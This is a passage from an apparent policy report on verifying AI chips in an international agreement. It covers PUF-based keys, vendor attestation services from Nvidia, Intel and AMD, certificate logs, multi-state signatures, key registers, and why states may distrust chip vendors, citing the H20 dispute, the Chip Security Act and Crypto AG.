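A rigged chip could contain a working SRAM PUF but derive its key from its serial number instead, like the rigged generator described earlier. Asking for the raw pattern wouldn't rule this out, because the chip could return a made-up pattern and flip a few bits each time to imitate noise. A laboratory could in principle use the attackers' own methods to image the cells directly and compare them with the chip's output, but only on chips it could risk damaging.

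Enrolment is the other weak point. Kietzmann and colleagues offer two methods. In one, the device sends its raw pattern to an outside party, which calculates the helper data. That party can then compute the key, so B is no better off than with a key injected at the factory. In the other, the chip calculates the helper data itself and the pattern stays on the chip. This is better for B, provided that the circuit does what its designers say.

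A copied fingerprint is also worse than a copied random key in one respect, because enrolling the chip again does not keep the key secret from whoever has the copy. The chip can enrol with a new random codeword and get new helper data, but if the key is a hash of the reading, as in the procedure above, it stays the same. Designs that derive the key from the codeword do get a new key, but anyone with the old pattern and the new helper data can compute it.

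### Enrolment by inspectors

Inspectors who watched each chip make its key, as suggested earlier, could record the public key, the serial number and a hash of the helper data in a register that B controls. B could then check a chip's signature against this register without a vendor certificate. B could also detect altered helper data, which *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) warns can leak information about the key in badly designed systems. The paper also finds that publishing several sets of helper data for one biased fingerprint leaks slightly more information, so the design should use somewhat more cells if both the vendor and the inspectors enroll a chip.

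The register would not show that the key came from the memory cells, or that nobody else had it.

The inspectors could also record the raw pattern of a separate block of memory, used only for identification, and read it again on a later visit. *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* tests a similar scheme for catching counterfeits, which recognises genuine chips by their start-up patterns. If 1,024 cells behaved like those in the 708-device study, about 60 would differ between two readings of the same chip and about 490 between readings of different chips, so an accidental match is practically impossible. This check would reveal whether A had swapped one honest chip for another, but not whether A had added a probe to the original. It also wouldn't work remotely, since A could record the pattern and replay it. The inspectors should not record the block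 that produces the signing key, because B could then forge the chip's signatures and A would have good reason to refuse.

The timing of enrolment is a bigger problem. Factories switch chips on to test them, and whoever runs that test may be able to read the start-up pattern. Inspectors who arrive later cannot know whether anyone has read it. Adding a random number from B, as in the joint-key scheme, would help less than it seems to, because the chip would have to store that number, probably encrypted with the PUF key, and A could decrypt it with a copy of the pattern. The inspectors would therefore need to be present when each chip is first powered on, probably at the factory that made it.

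Storage and computing needs would be very small. A kilobyte per chip comes to about a gigabyte for a million chips, and reconstructing a key took only milliseconds on the small processors that Kietzmann and colleagues tested. Staffing would be a much larger burden. If two inspectors each spent five minutes on every chip, a million chips would take about 167,000 working hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Connecting B's recording equipment to the factory's existing test machines could cut this to seconds per chip, but B would then need a permanent presence at every test site and would have to protect its equipment there.

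Sampling can't replace this work, because B has nothing to compare an unenrolled chip with. On later visits, inspectors could reduce costs by re-measuring only a random selection. Cankaya considers PUFs a helpful layer of defence but would not rely on them alone, and his design keeps cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware for as long as it is in use.

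## Who vouches for the key: vendor services and local verification

No treaty body keeps a register of AI chip keys today, so a verifier relies on certificates. The party that issues them, called an attestation certificate authority, is normally the vendor. B would depend on Nvidia for nearly everything it would check a chip against, even though Nvidia lets customers check its certificates themselves instead of asking Nvidia for a verdict.

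### From the chip to Nvidia's root

The five certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted from an H100 system form this chain:

| Certificate | Whose key it vouches for | Who signs it | Where the checking program gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nvidia's root authority | The root authority itself | Its own stored copy |
| Model | The authority for one chip model | The root authority | Nvidia's driver |
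| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | The model authority | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | One chip, for life | The provisioner | The chip |
| Attestation | The same chip running particular firmware | The chip, with its device identity key | The chip |

The chip signs the last certificate itself. When its firmware changes, its attestation key changes too, and the chip certifies the new key without contacting Nvidia. Nvidia therefore has to certify each chip only once, during manufacturing.

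That certificate depends on several separate keys. Nvidia says that for its switch trays, which connect the chips in a rack, a central service manages the root key, headquarters holds the next-level key, and the keys that certify individual devices belong to the manufacturing facilities. If the chain for AI chips works the same way, someone who controlled one factory's signing key could certify a key kept on an ordinary server, and the false chain would still verify against the root key.

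Such a certificate could last a very long time. In a sample verdict that Intel (2026) published for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the device certificates expire on 31 December 9999. In practice, a false or stolen device key stays acceptable until Nvidia revokes it.

Nvidia publishes the fingerprints of some of its root and intermediate certificates in its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* listing, so B can confirm that it has the same root as everyone else rather than one prepared specially for B. However, B still cannot see which keys Nvidia has certified.

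### Reference values and revocation

A genuine chip can run bad firmware, so the checking program also needs reference values. Nvidia generates these whenever it builds a new version of its driver or of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip, and signs them in files called reference integrity manifests. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its manifest service, the manifests cover firmware, hardware settings and the chip's state while running.

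The checking program chooses the manifests by the driver and VBIOS versions named in the chip's own report. A pass therefore means the chip is running some version Nvidia has published, which may not be the version A and B agreed on. An old version with a known flaw could pass if its manifest's certificate was still valid. To prevent this, B would need its own list of permitted versions.

Genuine chips can fail the comparison. Nvidia introduced a repair for some Hopper chips that burns fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the chips' measurements to values that older drivers did not recognise, so working chips failed attestation. In its advisory, Nvidia said these failures were not a security problem and told customers to upgrade the driver. A cloud customer can accept that explanation, but B would have trouble confirming it without Nvidia's help.

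The last input is revocation status. The checking program sends Nvidia's server a certificate's serial number, and the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the answer is valid for one day. Nvidia's software can store answers, but according to Nvidia's *OCSP Client* page, it doesn't keep an answer past the next update time listed in it.

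So if Nvidia stopped answering, B would have about a day to decide what to do. A strict checking program would reject every chip, and A would appear to be in violation through no fault of its own. A lenient one would keep accepting chips, including any whose keys had been stolen since the last answer. The two states would have to agree on a rule in advance, because they would probably prefer different rules once the service had failed.

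### A verdict from Nvidia or a check by B

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service takes these inputs and returns a verdict. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work for Intel and Nvidia, list its steps. With B as the customer, the exchange would run like this:

1. Software on A's server collects the chip's report and certificates and sends them to the service.
2. The service fetches the manifests from Nvidia's manifest service.
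3. It asks Nvidia's revocation service about the certificates behind the report and the manifests.
4. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. It signs a short file with the result, and B checks that signature.

Nvidia also offers a local verifier, a program that the customer runs. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a mixture of local comparison and cloud services:

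1. Software on A's server collects the report and certificates and sends them to B.
2. B's program checks the certificate chain against its stored copy of Nvidia's root.
3. It fetches the manifests from Nvidia, or reads copies that B saved earlier.
4. It asks Nvidia's revocation service about the certificates.
5. It compares the measurements and reaches its own verdict.

With the remote service, B sees only the result and has to trust that Nvidia made the comparison honestly. Nvidia can also change the service's rules, so the same chip with the same driver can pass one day and fail the next. According to Nvidia's *Releases* page, the service passed chips running certain pre-release drivers until December 2024, when it began to fail them unless the customer asked for an exception. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service says it runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can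 itself produce attestations, but this gives B another device whose signature it has to believe.

Even so, Nvidia labels the remote service "Most Secure" in the title of its page on the subject. One reason is that someone with administrator rights on the chip's server could tamper with a local verifier running there, as Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification* warns. The word "local" can be misleading, because a verifier on A's server is local to the chip, but B needs one on its own computers. Nvidia's guidance allows something close to this by accepting a local verifier that runs inside a separate attestation service.

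Intel runs such a service for its customers. It originally forwarded every Nvidia report to Nvidia's remote service. If Nvidia's service was down, Intel issued no result. A long delay could also prevent a result, because the nonce might expire. Intel now offers the local verifier as an alternative, though it still gets the manifests and the certificates' revocation status from Nvidia.

Those requests also give Nvidia information. Nvidia states in its privacy notices for remote attestation and the manifest service, which have the same wording, that it collects internet addresses and the unique identities of chips. A revocation query about a device certificate necessarily identifies one chip. If B checked each of A's 100,000 chips every day, Nvidia would learn which chips A had declared and when B checked them. Nvidia's separate monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, might collect other data.

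Nvidia can also refuse the requests. It announced that its attestation services would require access keys from 15 August 2025 and warned that it would slow down requests without a key. Customers get the keys through an Nvidia account. Users without a commercial licence may use the services only for development.

B could reduce this dependence by saving files. Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* shows how to read manifests from a local disk, though its example still sends revocation queries to Nvidia's server. In April 2025, before the access keys were introduced, contributors to the IETF wiki listed Nvidia's manifests and downloaded one with a few commands. States could archive the manifests and compare copies, which would reveal a manifest altered for only one of them. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of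 manifests and revocation answers on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

### Intel's cached certificates and AMD's key service

Nvidia's protected mode also needs an Intel or AMD processor, so B would have to check a second vendor's chain. Intel and AMD have done more than Nvidia to let customers verify reports without contacting the vendor.

Intel at first required verifiers to use its online service. A processor signed each report with a group signature, which shows that a genuine Intel processor signed it without revealing which one. The verifier sent the report to Intel, which returned a signed verdict. In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative for data centres that uses ordinary signatures and certificates, and in April 2025 it closed the old service.

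Under the newer arrangement, a data centre downloads a certificate for each processor, along with revocation lists and a signed file that shows which firmware versions are up to date. It stores these on its own server and passes them to anyone who wants to check a report. Intel learns which processors the data centre has registered, but it doesn't see the later checks. The data centre has to replace the firmware file only about once a month, so it can stay offline much longer than it could with revocation answers that last a day. Removing the group signature would also help B, because B wants to count individual processors.

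AMD's current system for server processors, SEV-SNP, doesn't need a verdict service either. AMD runs an online Key Distribution Service, where a verifier submits a processor's identifier and firmware version numbers and receives the certificate for that processor's signing key. AMD also publishes a revocation list. The verifier can save the certificate and the list and check reports itself, using its own rules about which firmware versions are new enough. After a firmware update, the processor has a new signing key and the verifier needs a new certificate. Cloud companies can instead use a key that AMD issues to them, which can hide the identity of the individual processor. An agreement that relied on counting processors would have to forbid this option.

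AMD can certify a signing key for firmware that did not exist when it made the processor, without contacting the processor, so it must be able to compute the key. This suggests that AMD keeps the processor's secret or something equivalent. Intel's system works similarly. Nvidia's chips certify their own attestation keys, so nothing in the certificate chain requires Nvidia to keep a copy of the device key, although B cannot confirm that Nvidia kept no copy.

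| Arrangement | What the vendor learns | What the vendor can withhold or falsify | What works offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's remote service | The report, the chip's identity, the sender's internet address and the time | It can refuse service or sign a false verdict | Only checking the signature on an earlier verdict |
| Nvidia's local verifier | Which certificates and firmware versions the verifier asks about, and when | It can refuse manifests and revocation answers, certify a false key, or issue false reference values or a false revocation status | Signature checks and comparison with saved manifests; saved revocation answers until they expire |
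| Nvidia's Trust Outpost | Who the customer is, and which updates it requests | It can refuse the agreement or updates, and falsify the same things as above | The whole check, while the saved files remain valid |
| Intel's original service | Every report, though not which processor signed it | It could refuse service or sign a false verdict | Only checking the signature on an earlier verdict |
| Intel's cached certificates | Which processors the data centre registers | It can refuse certificates or updates, certify a false key, or issue false version lists or revocation lists | The whole check, until the files expire |
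| AMD's key service | Which processor and firmware version each certificate request concerns | It can refuse certificates, certify a false key, or issue a false revocation list | The whole check, until the firmware changes or the revocation list is out of date |

With local verification, B checks the chip's attestation itself rather than through the vendor, but it still relies on the vendor's root certificate, reference values and revocation lists. If Nvidia certified a false key, B's program would accept it. A vendor that favoured A could also add the hash of altered firmware to a manifest, or leave a stolen key off the revocation list. If it favoured B, it could make A look guilty by revoking the keys of chips that had not been tampered with.

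The weakness applies even if the vendor is honest. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, points out that attestation on Intel's servers depends on one Intel-signed program and its key. The researchers extracted that key from a processor that Intel's system listed as fully up to date, and could then sign any report on any machine. A verifier with a perfect local copy of Intel's files would have accepted the forgeries, because Intel had no reason to revoke the key.

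One advantage of saved files is that the vendor cannot change them afterwards. To deceive B with a saved manifest, the vendor would have to include the false value before B downloaded the file. But B would also miss genuine security warnings issued later. Saved manifests also go out of date. In Intel's sample verdict, the certificates behind them expire in late 2027.

### Public logs of issued certificates

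B could ask the vendor to publish every certificate it issues. The Trusted Computing Group similarly recommends recording published software in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The group acknowledges that the log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but argues that it would prevent an operator from installing a malicious version and hiding it.

Web browsers already rely on logs of certificates. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other websites. Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

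These logs use a tree of hashes. Suppose a log has four certificates, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ || *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ || *h*₄)

top = H(*h*₁₂ || *h*₃₄)

The operator signs and publishes the top hash. To prove that the log contains the third certificate, it sends B only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. B hashes the certificate to get *h*₃, combines that with *h*₄ and then *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the published top hash. For a million certificates, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The operator can also prove that today's tree includes all of yesterday's entries, so it cannot quietly delete one. It could still show each state a different tree, but A and B could detect this by comparing top hashes.

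For AI chips, B's program could reject any device certificate that arrived without such a proof, and the chips would not need to change. On Nvidia's chain, the log would have to include only the certificates issued by Nvidia's own authorities, because each chip signs its later certificate itself.

False entries in the log are hard to notice. Google knows which certificates it requested for its websites, but a false chip certificate looks like any other serial number and public key. A might use one to have an ordinary server sign reports in place of a real chip, freeing that chip for undeclared work. If the vendor had made 1,000,000 chips and the log had 1,000,500 certificates, B could ask about the other 500. But B would need reliable production figures to find the discrepancy, and the vendor could reply that those chips had failed a final test and been scrapped. The vendor might also assign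 a scrapped chip's serial number to a false key so that the totals matched.

Logs also cannot reveal a copied key, because the copy uses the original's certificate and adds no new entry. A complete log would make the vendor's production volume public, and the vendor may consider that number a trade secret, while its government may consider it a military secret. Logging only hashes of the certificates would hide the serial numbers but not the total.

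### Signatures from several states

Another approach is to require more than one signature on each chip's key. A, B and some neutral states could each issue a certificate, and every verifier could require a minimum number of certificates. Or the states could use a threshold signature, where each holds a share of one signing key and any *k* of the *n* holders can sign together.

Certifying a false key then takes *k* dishonest signers, while blocking a genuine key takes *n* − *k* + 1. With five signers and a threshold of three, both take three. If the threshold were four, four signers would have to collude to certify a false key, but any two could block a real one. These numbers assume that the signers are independent. If two of the five reliably sided with A, A would already have three signatures, including its own, and would need only the remainder from others. Always requiring signatures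 from both A and B would avoid that problem, but B could then keep A's new data centre out of service by refusing to sign.

The signers also need evidence of their own. If each one just signed the vendor's list of public keys, five signatures would provide no more assurance than the vendor's alone. The signers would need to have watched the chips generate their keys, or at least examined the chips.

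Some current hardware isn't designed for this. Nvidia's servers may include separate security chips, which it calls external roots of trust, but Nvidia (2026) specifies that it does not support anyone else's attestation certificates on them. Because a certificate is a signed statement about a public key, B can still store it on its own computers and match it to the key that the device uses.

A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, allows several organisations to certify a device's key, each under its own root. It also describes how a certificate stops working when the inputs used to derive the key change. States should therefore certify a key that doesn't depend on the firmware, such as the device identity key on an Nvidia chip or the factory identity key in Caliptra. Otherwise, every firmware update could require them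 to sign new certificates.

Several states could sign the reference values too. B's program would accept a firmware hash only if both the vendor and the states had signed it, so the vendor could not quietly add a hash to the list. The signers would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the file whose hash they were signing. This review would delay the fix for a serious flaw. Until enough states had approved the fix, A would have to run vulnerable firmware or fail attestation.

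Control over revocation is harder to share. If any one state could revoke a key, it could disable a rival's chips, but if every state had to agree, A could block the revocation of a stolen key that it was using. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that customers stop using a device with a revoked certificate and replace it.

### A register of keys

The register suggested earlier for chips with PUFs could cover any AI chip, with a treaty body in charge of it. Chuang and colleagues mention a simple version of this as a defence against their own attack. Users would accept only particular processors that they know to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain projects are already adopting the idea. For an AI agreement, inspectors could add each chip when A installs it:

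1. They connect the chip to their own test computer, with no other network connection.
2. They send it a fresh nonce and check the signed reply.
3. They record the device identity key, the serial number and the chip's location, and check that the key is not already in the register.
4. A and B both sign the entry and keep copies.

From then on, B would ignore any key outside the register, no matter how many the vendor certified, so it would no longer need production figures. It also would not need the vendor's revocation service to reject a compromised chip, because the treaty body could remove the chip's entry. One entry could also last for the chip's lifetime.

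A register would protect B against false certificates, even for chips that left the factory years ago, but not against keys that someone had already copied. The inspectors must also be sure that the reply comes from the chip in front of them. Chuang and colleagues showed that one computer could present another's Nvidia attestation as its own, so the inspectors should use their own isolated equipment.

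The register would need constant maintenance. If A had 100,000 chips and replaced 5% of them each year, inspectors would have to register about 14 new chips a day. They could make fewer visits by registering spares in advance and keeping them under seal.

A would worry about secrecy, since a full register shows where all of A's chips are. The register could instead contain a hash of each entry combined with random padding, and A could reveal an entry's contents only when B selected that chip for inspection. B would still learn the total number of chips, but many agreements would probably require A to declare that anyway. A hash tree would suit this register better than it suits the vendor's log, because A and B have signed every entry and either could recognise one it had not approved.

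Inspectors might also record a property of the chip that does not depend on a stored key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a graphics chip by the timing of its memory operations, without a vendor key or special hardware. The method is meant for customers who rent a consumer-grade Blackwell card. Before relying on it, B would need evidence that A, with full control of the machine, could not imitate another chip's timings.

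Even a perfect register would show only which chip had signed. B would still need the vendor's reference values, unless other states could inspect the source code and approve their own reference values.

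## The vendor and its government as parties to be trusted

Even with a register of keys, B would still depend on the company that designed the chip and wrote its firmware. That company might deceive B for its own reasons, obey a secret order from its government, or lose its keys to a spy. Nvidia is the most important case, and since 2025 Chinese and American officials have argued publicly about what its chips can do.

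China fears that Nvidia chips in China could leak information or be shut down remotely, and that those in the United States could produce false attestations. The public dispute has been almost entirely about chips in China, but an agreement that bound both countries would also have to address false attestations from chips in the United States.

### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 processor to comply with American export limits so that it could be sold in China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit relevant materials, Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed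 that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips.

Reports word the allegation differently. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a version in which the chips themselves "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. This is a stronger claim, because a company can develop a technique without building it into a particular product.

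Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August it added that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. These statements deny remote control but do not deny that a chip can be located. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that, by Nvidia's account, its chips can already gather the data that location checks need.

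Tang's report contains no technical evidence from either side. The regulator named no circuit, firmware function or network message, and Nvidia published nothing that an outside laboratory could check. If Nvidia gave the regulator documents privately, outsiders cannot judge them.

The lack of published evidence from China is only weak support for Nvidia. A state that found a backdoor might keep quiet about it, either to exploit it or to hide how good its laboratories are. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Beijing has used American export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies. The episode could therefore reflect a sincere fear, an effort to promote domestic chips, or both. It also shows that a vendor's denial does little to reassure a government that already suspects the vendor.

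### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers did make these calls. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced a House version. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the bill as a response to the smuggling of restricted chips into China. The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to include location-verification technology in them before export.

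According to CSIS, the original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. It also required the Departments of Commerce and Defense to study further features, such as tamper protection and limits on a chip's performance, which the government could make compulsory within two years. The bill did not require a kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that some American lawmakers wanted remote control over exported chips, though this is not evidence that the H20 had such a feature.

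The bill has since become more flexible. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site, so the law could take effect without any change to the chip. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a customer who knew the schedule could move chips in or out beforehand.

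Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which the president is unlikely to veto. An advocate for AI security legislation told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

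Industry has mostly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the interview. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's claim is plausible, since the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling location verification by software "technically feasible to develop".

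If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia let its trade association publicly cast doubt on something its own engineers considered practical. Companies often do this when they face regulation. But B would be relying on Nvidia's statements about what its chips can and cannot do, and in this case those statements may have depended on the audience.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The requirement is Nvidia's own, not a government regulation. The service was largely optional before then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

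Nvidia's announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool for verifying the identity and location of customers' products for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool also monitors machine health and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. It is free, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

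The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a nonce and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. However, a computer near the server could answer for a distant chip if it had the chip's private key, so the location check depends on that key staying secret.

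Besides the cloud company, Nvidia and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also see the records. Nvidia runs the tool as a managed service, and the Bureau, which enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) likewise describes the tool as a source of evidence for these audits, which is different from a live feed to the government. Nvidia has released the software as open source, so a suspicious customer can read it, but the code does not reveal what the firmware inside the chip does.

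Fleet Intelligence is an early example of chip attestation serving a state. The foreign cloud company is the prover, the Commerce Department is the verifier, and Nvidia, an American vendor, is the intermediary. This works for the US government because it can inspect, subpoena and punish Nvidia. China could do none of these things if it received similar records about data centres in Texas.

The evidence has gaps even for Washington. A smuggler can leave the software off, and many data centres keep some chips switched off or disconnected from the internet, so a missing signal does not prove that a chip has been diverted. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

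Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia also said it would apply new American rules on renting chips remotely to its business worldwide, and urged Congress to write those rules into law. None of this contradicts its denial of August 2025, because a monitoring tool that customers knowingly install is not a secret backdoor, and the announcement does not mention remote shutdown. But within 16 months, under heavy pressure from Washington, Nvidia went from reassuring Chinese regulators to requiring foreign customers to document where their chips are. A state that relied on Nvidia's present policy would have to consider that more pressure might change it again.

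### Whether outsiders could get inside the vendor

Even if a vendor and its government are both honest, an intruder could still get inside the vendor. Two sets of allegations from late 2026 bear on this risk, but neither has been proved.

In November, news outlets reported that American officials suspected someone with access to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of having ties to Chinese intelligence. The person had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) places the case among wider accusations that China is trying to infiltrate Western technology companies.

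Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his opening statement, he said that the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia has created a post for a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board.

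These allegations concern a person's access and the sale of chips. They do not include copying a signing key or altering a design, and a chief executive would not normally handle keys or designs. Still, an intelligence service that could reach the top of the company might also try to recruit the much less visible employees who do.

The case also casts doubt on the vendor's record-keeping. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and very little money. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire considers this at least a massive compliance failure. Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed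 had received. If Nvidia cannot or will not give that number to its own legislature, a rival state should not expect Nvidia's records to reveal undeclared chips.

The other allegation comes from the extortion group INC Ransom, which claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes from Nvidia, including engineering files. *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom* (Naprys, 2026) reported the claim on 3 December, when Nvidia had not confirmed the theft. A day later, the headline of *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the company's bosses as apparently not very bothered.

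Extortion groups have an incentive to exaggerate, and engineering files may not include signing keys, which careful companies keep in hardware security modules. But thieves did take Nvidia signing certificates in 2022, so the theft of a signing key is plausible. Design documents would help an attacker even without a key. If they explained the H100's undocumented registers, for example, the thieves could know more about the chip's weak points than the inspectors of a state that obeyed the rules.

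A vendor infiltrated by foreign intelligence is a problem for its own government too. If Chinese intelligence could obtain a factory's signing key, Washington could no longer rely on Nvidia's certificates for chips in China, even if it trusted Nvidia completely.

### Attestations from a Chinese vendor

An agreement would also have to cover chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Suppose a Huawei chip in Shenzhen signed a report that it was running approved firmware, and the report's certificate chain led to a Huawei root key. To accept the report, the US government would have to believe that Huawei had certified only genuine chips and would refuse a request from the Chinese government to do otherwise.

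It almost certainly would not. American law has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2019, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which, if true, would make its production figures hard to accept. Congress distrusts even much simpler Chinese components. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a provision that would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips, which mostly manage electrical power, though its supporters also want to protect American producers.

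From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff examined its equipment's code, supervised by a board led by British officials. In 2019 the board reported that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had reviewed matched the software running in British networks. British officials attributed the defects in the equipment to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. Even with a willing vendor and a friendly customer, nine years of access did not produce confidence in telephone equipment, which is less sensitive than a rival's most advanced AI.

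In practice, attestation through vendors would give Washington evidence about part of China's computing power but give Beijing almost none about America's. China has many Nvidia chips, legal and smuggled, so Washington could in principle obtain signatures that it has some reason to believe. American data centres have no comparable stock of Huawei chips. Beijing would therefore have little reason to accept such an arrangement, and a strong incentive to replace its Nvidia chips with domestic ones.

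### Reputation against secret orders

The usual argument for trusting vendors is that they would lose too much by cheating. CSIS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s and that gave the government access to the keys. Foreign companies advertised alternatives without such access, and American firms lost sales. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about American control through its software. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees worries about tracking and about backdoors as the same commercial problem, because both could lead foreign customers to lose trust and turn to Huawei.

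This is a good argument against putting a backdoor in every chip. Customers would hold millions of copies, some of them have excellent laboratories, and one discovery could damage sales everywhere. The argument is much weaker against a false attestation, which might require only one extra certificate for a key on a government server. No customer would receive a defective product, and few people at the company would need to know. Under the covert model, if exposure would cost $100 billion but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss would be $10 million, which a government could easily outweigh with a contract or a threat.

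Reputation also matters less in a market that the vendor has already lost. American export controls determine which chips Nvidia may sell in China, so the company may gain little from good behaviour towards Beijing. But it still has to consider customers in other countries, who would notice if China proved that it had lied.

A government can legally compel a vendor to act against its commercial interests. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel a company to sign code. The episode shows that an American company can resist, at least when the order is public and its customers are watching. An order under national security law might also ban the company from disclosing it, and the company then could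 not rally its customers or prove afterwards that it had refused. Chinese companies have even less room to challenge their government in court.

A government's control of a vendor can stay secret for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments during and after the Cold War. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines. The company's good reputation made the operation valuable but did not restrain its owners. The Soviet Union and China avoided its machines because they suspected it had ties to the West.

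Choosing a vendor from a neutral country would not necessarily solve the problem, since Crypto AG's customers had also chosen a neutral supplier. B could tell from a vendor's nationality which government could most easily give it orders, but not who secretly owned it or had an agent on its staff. Some states might still hope that a neutral vendor would be enough, and CSIS expects European and Israeli companies to benefit from doubts about American chips.

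## Tamper-resistant packaging and physical access

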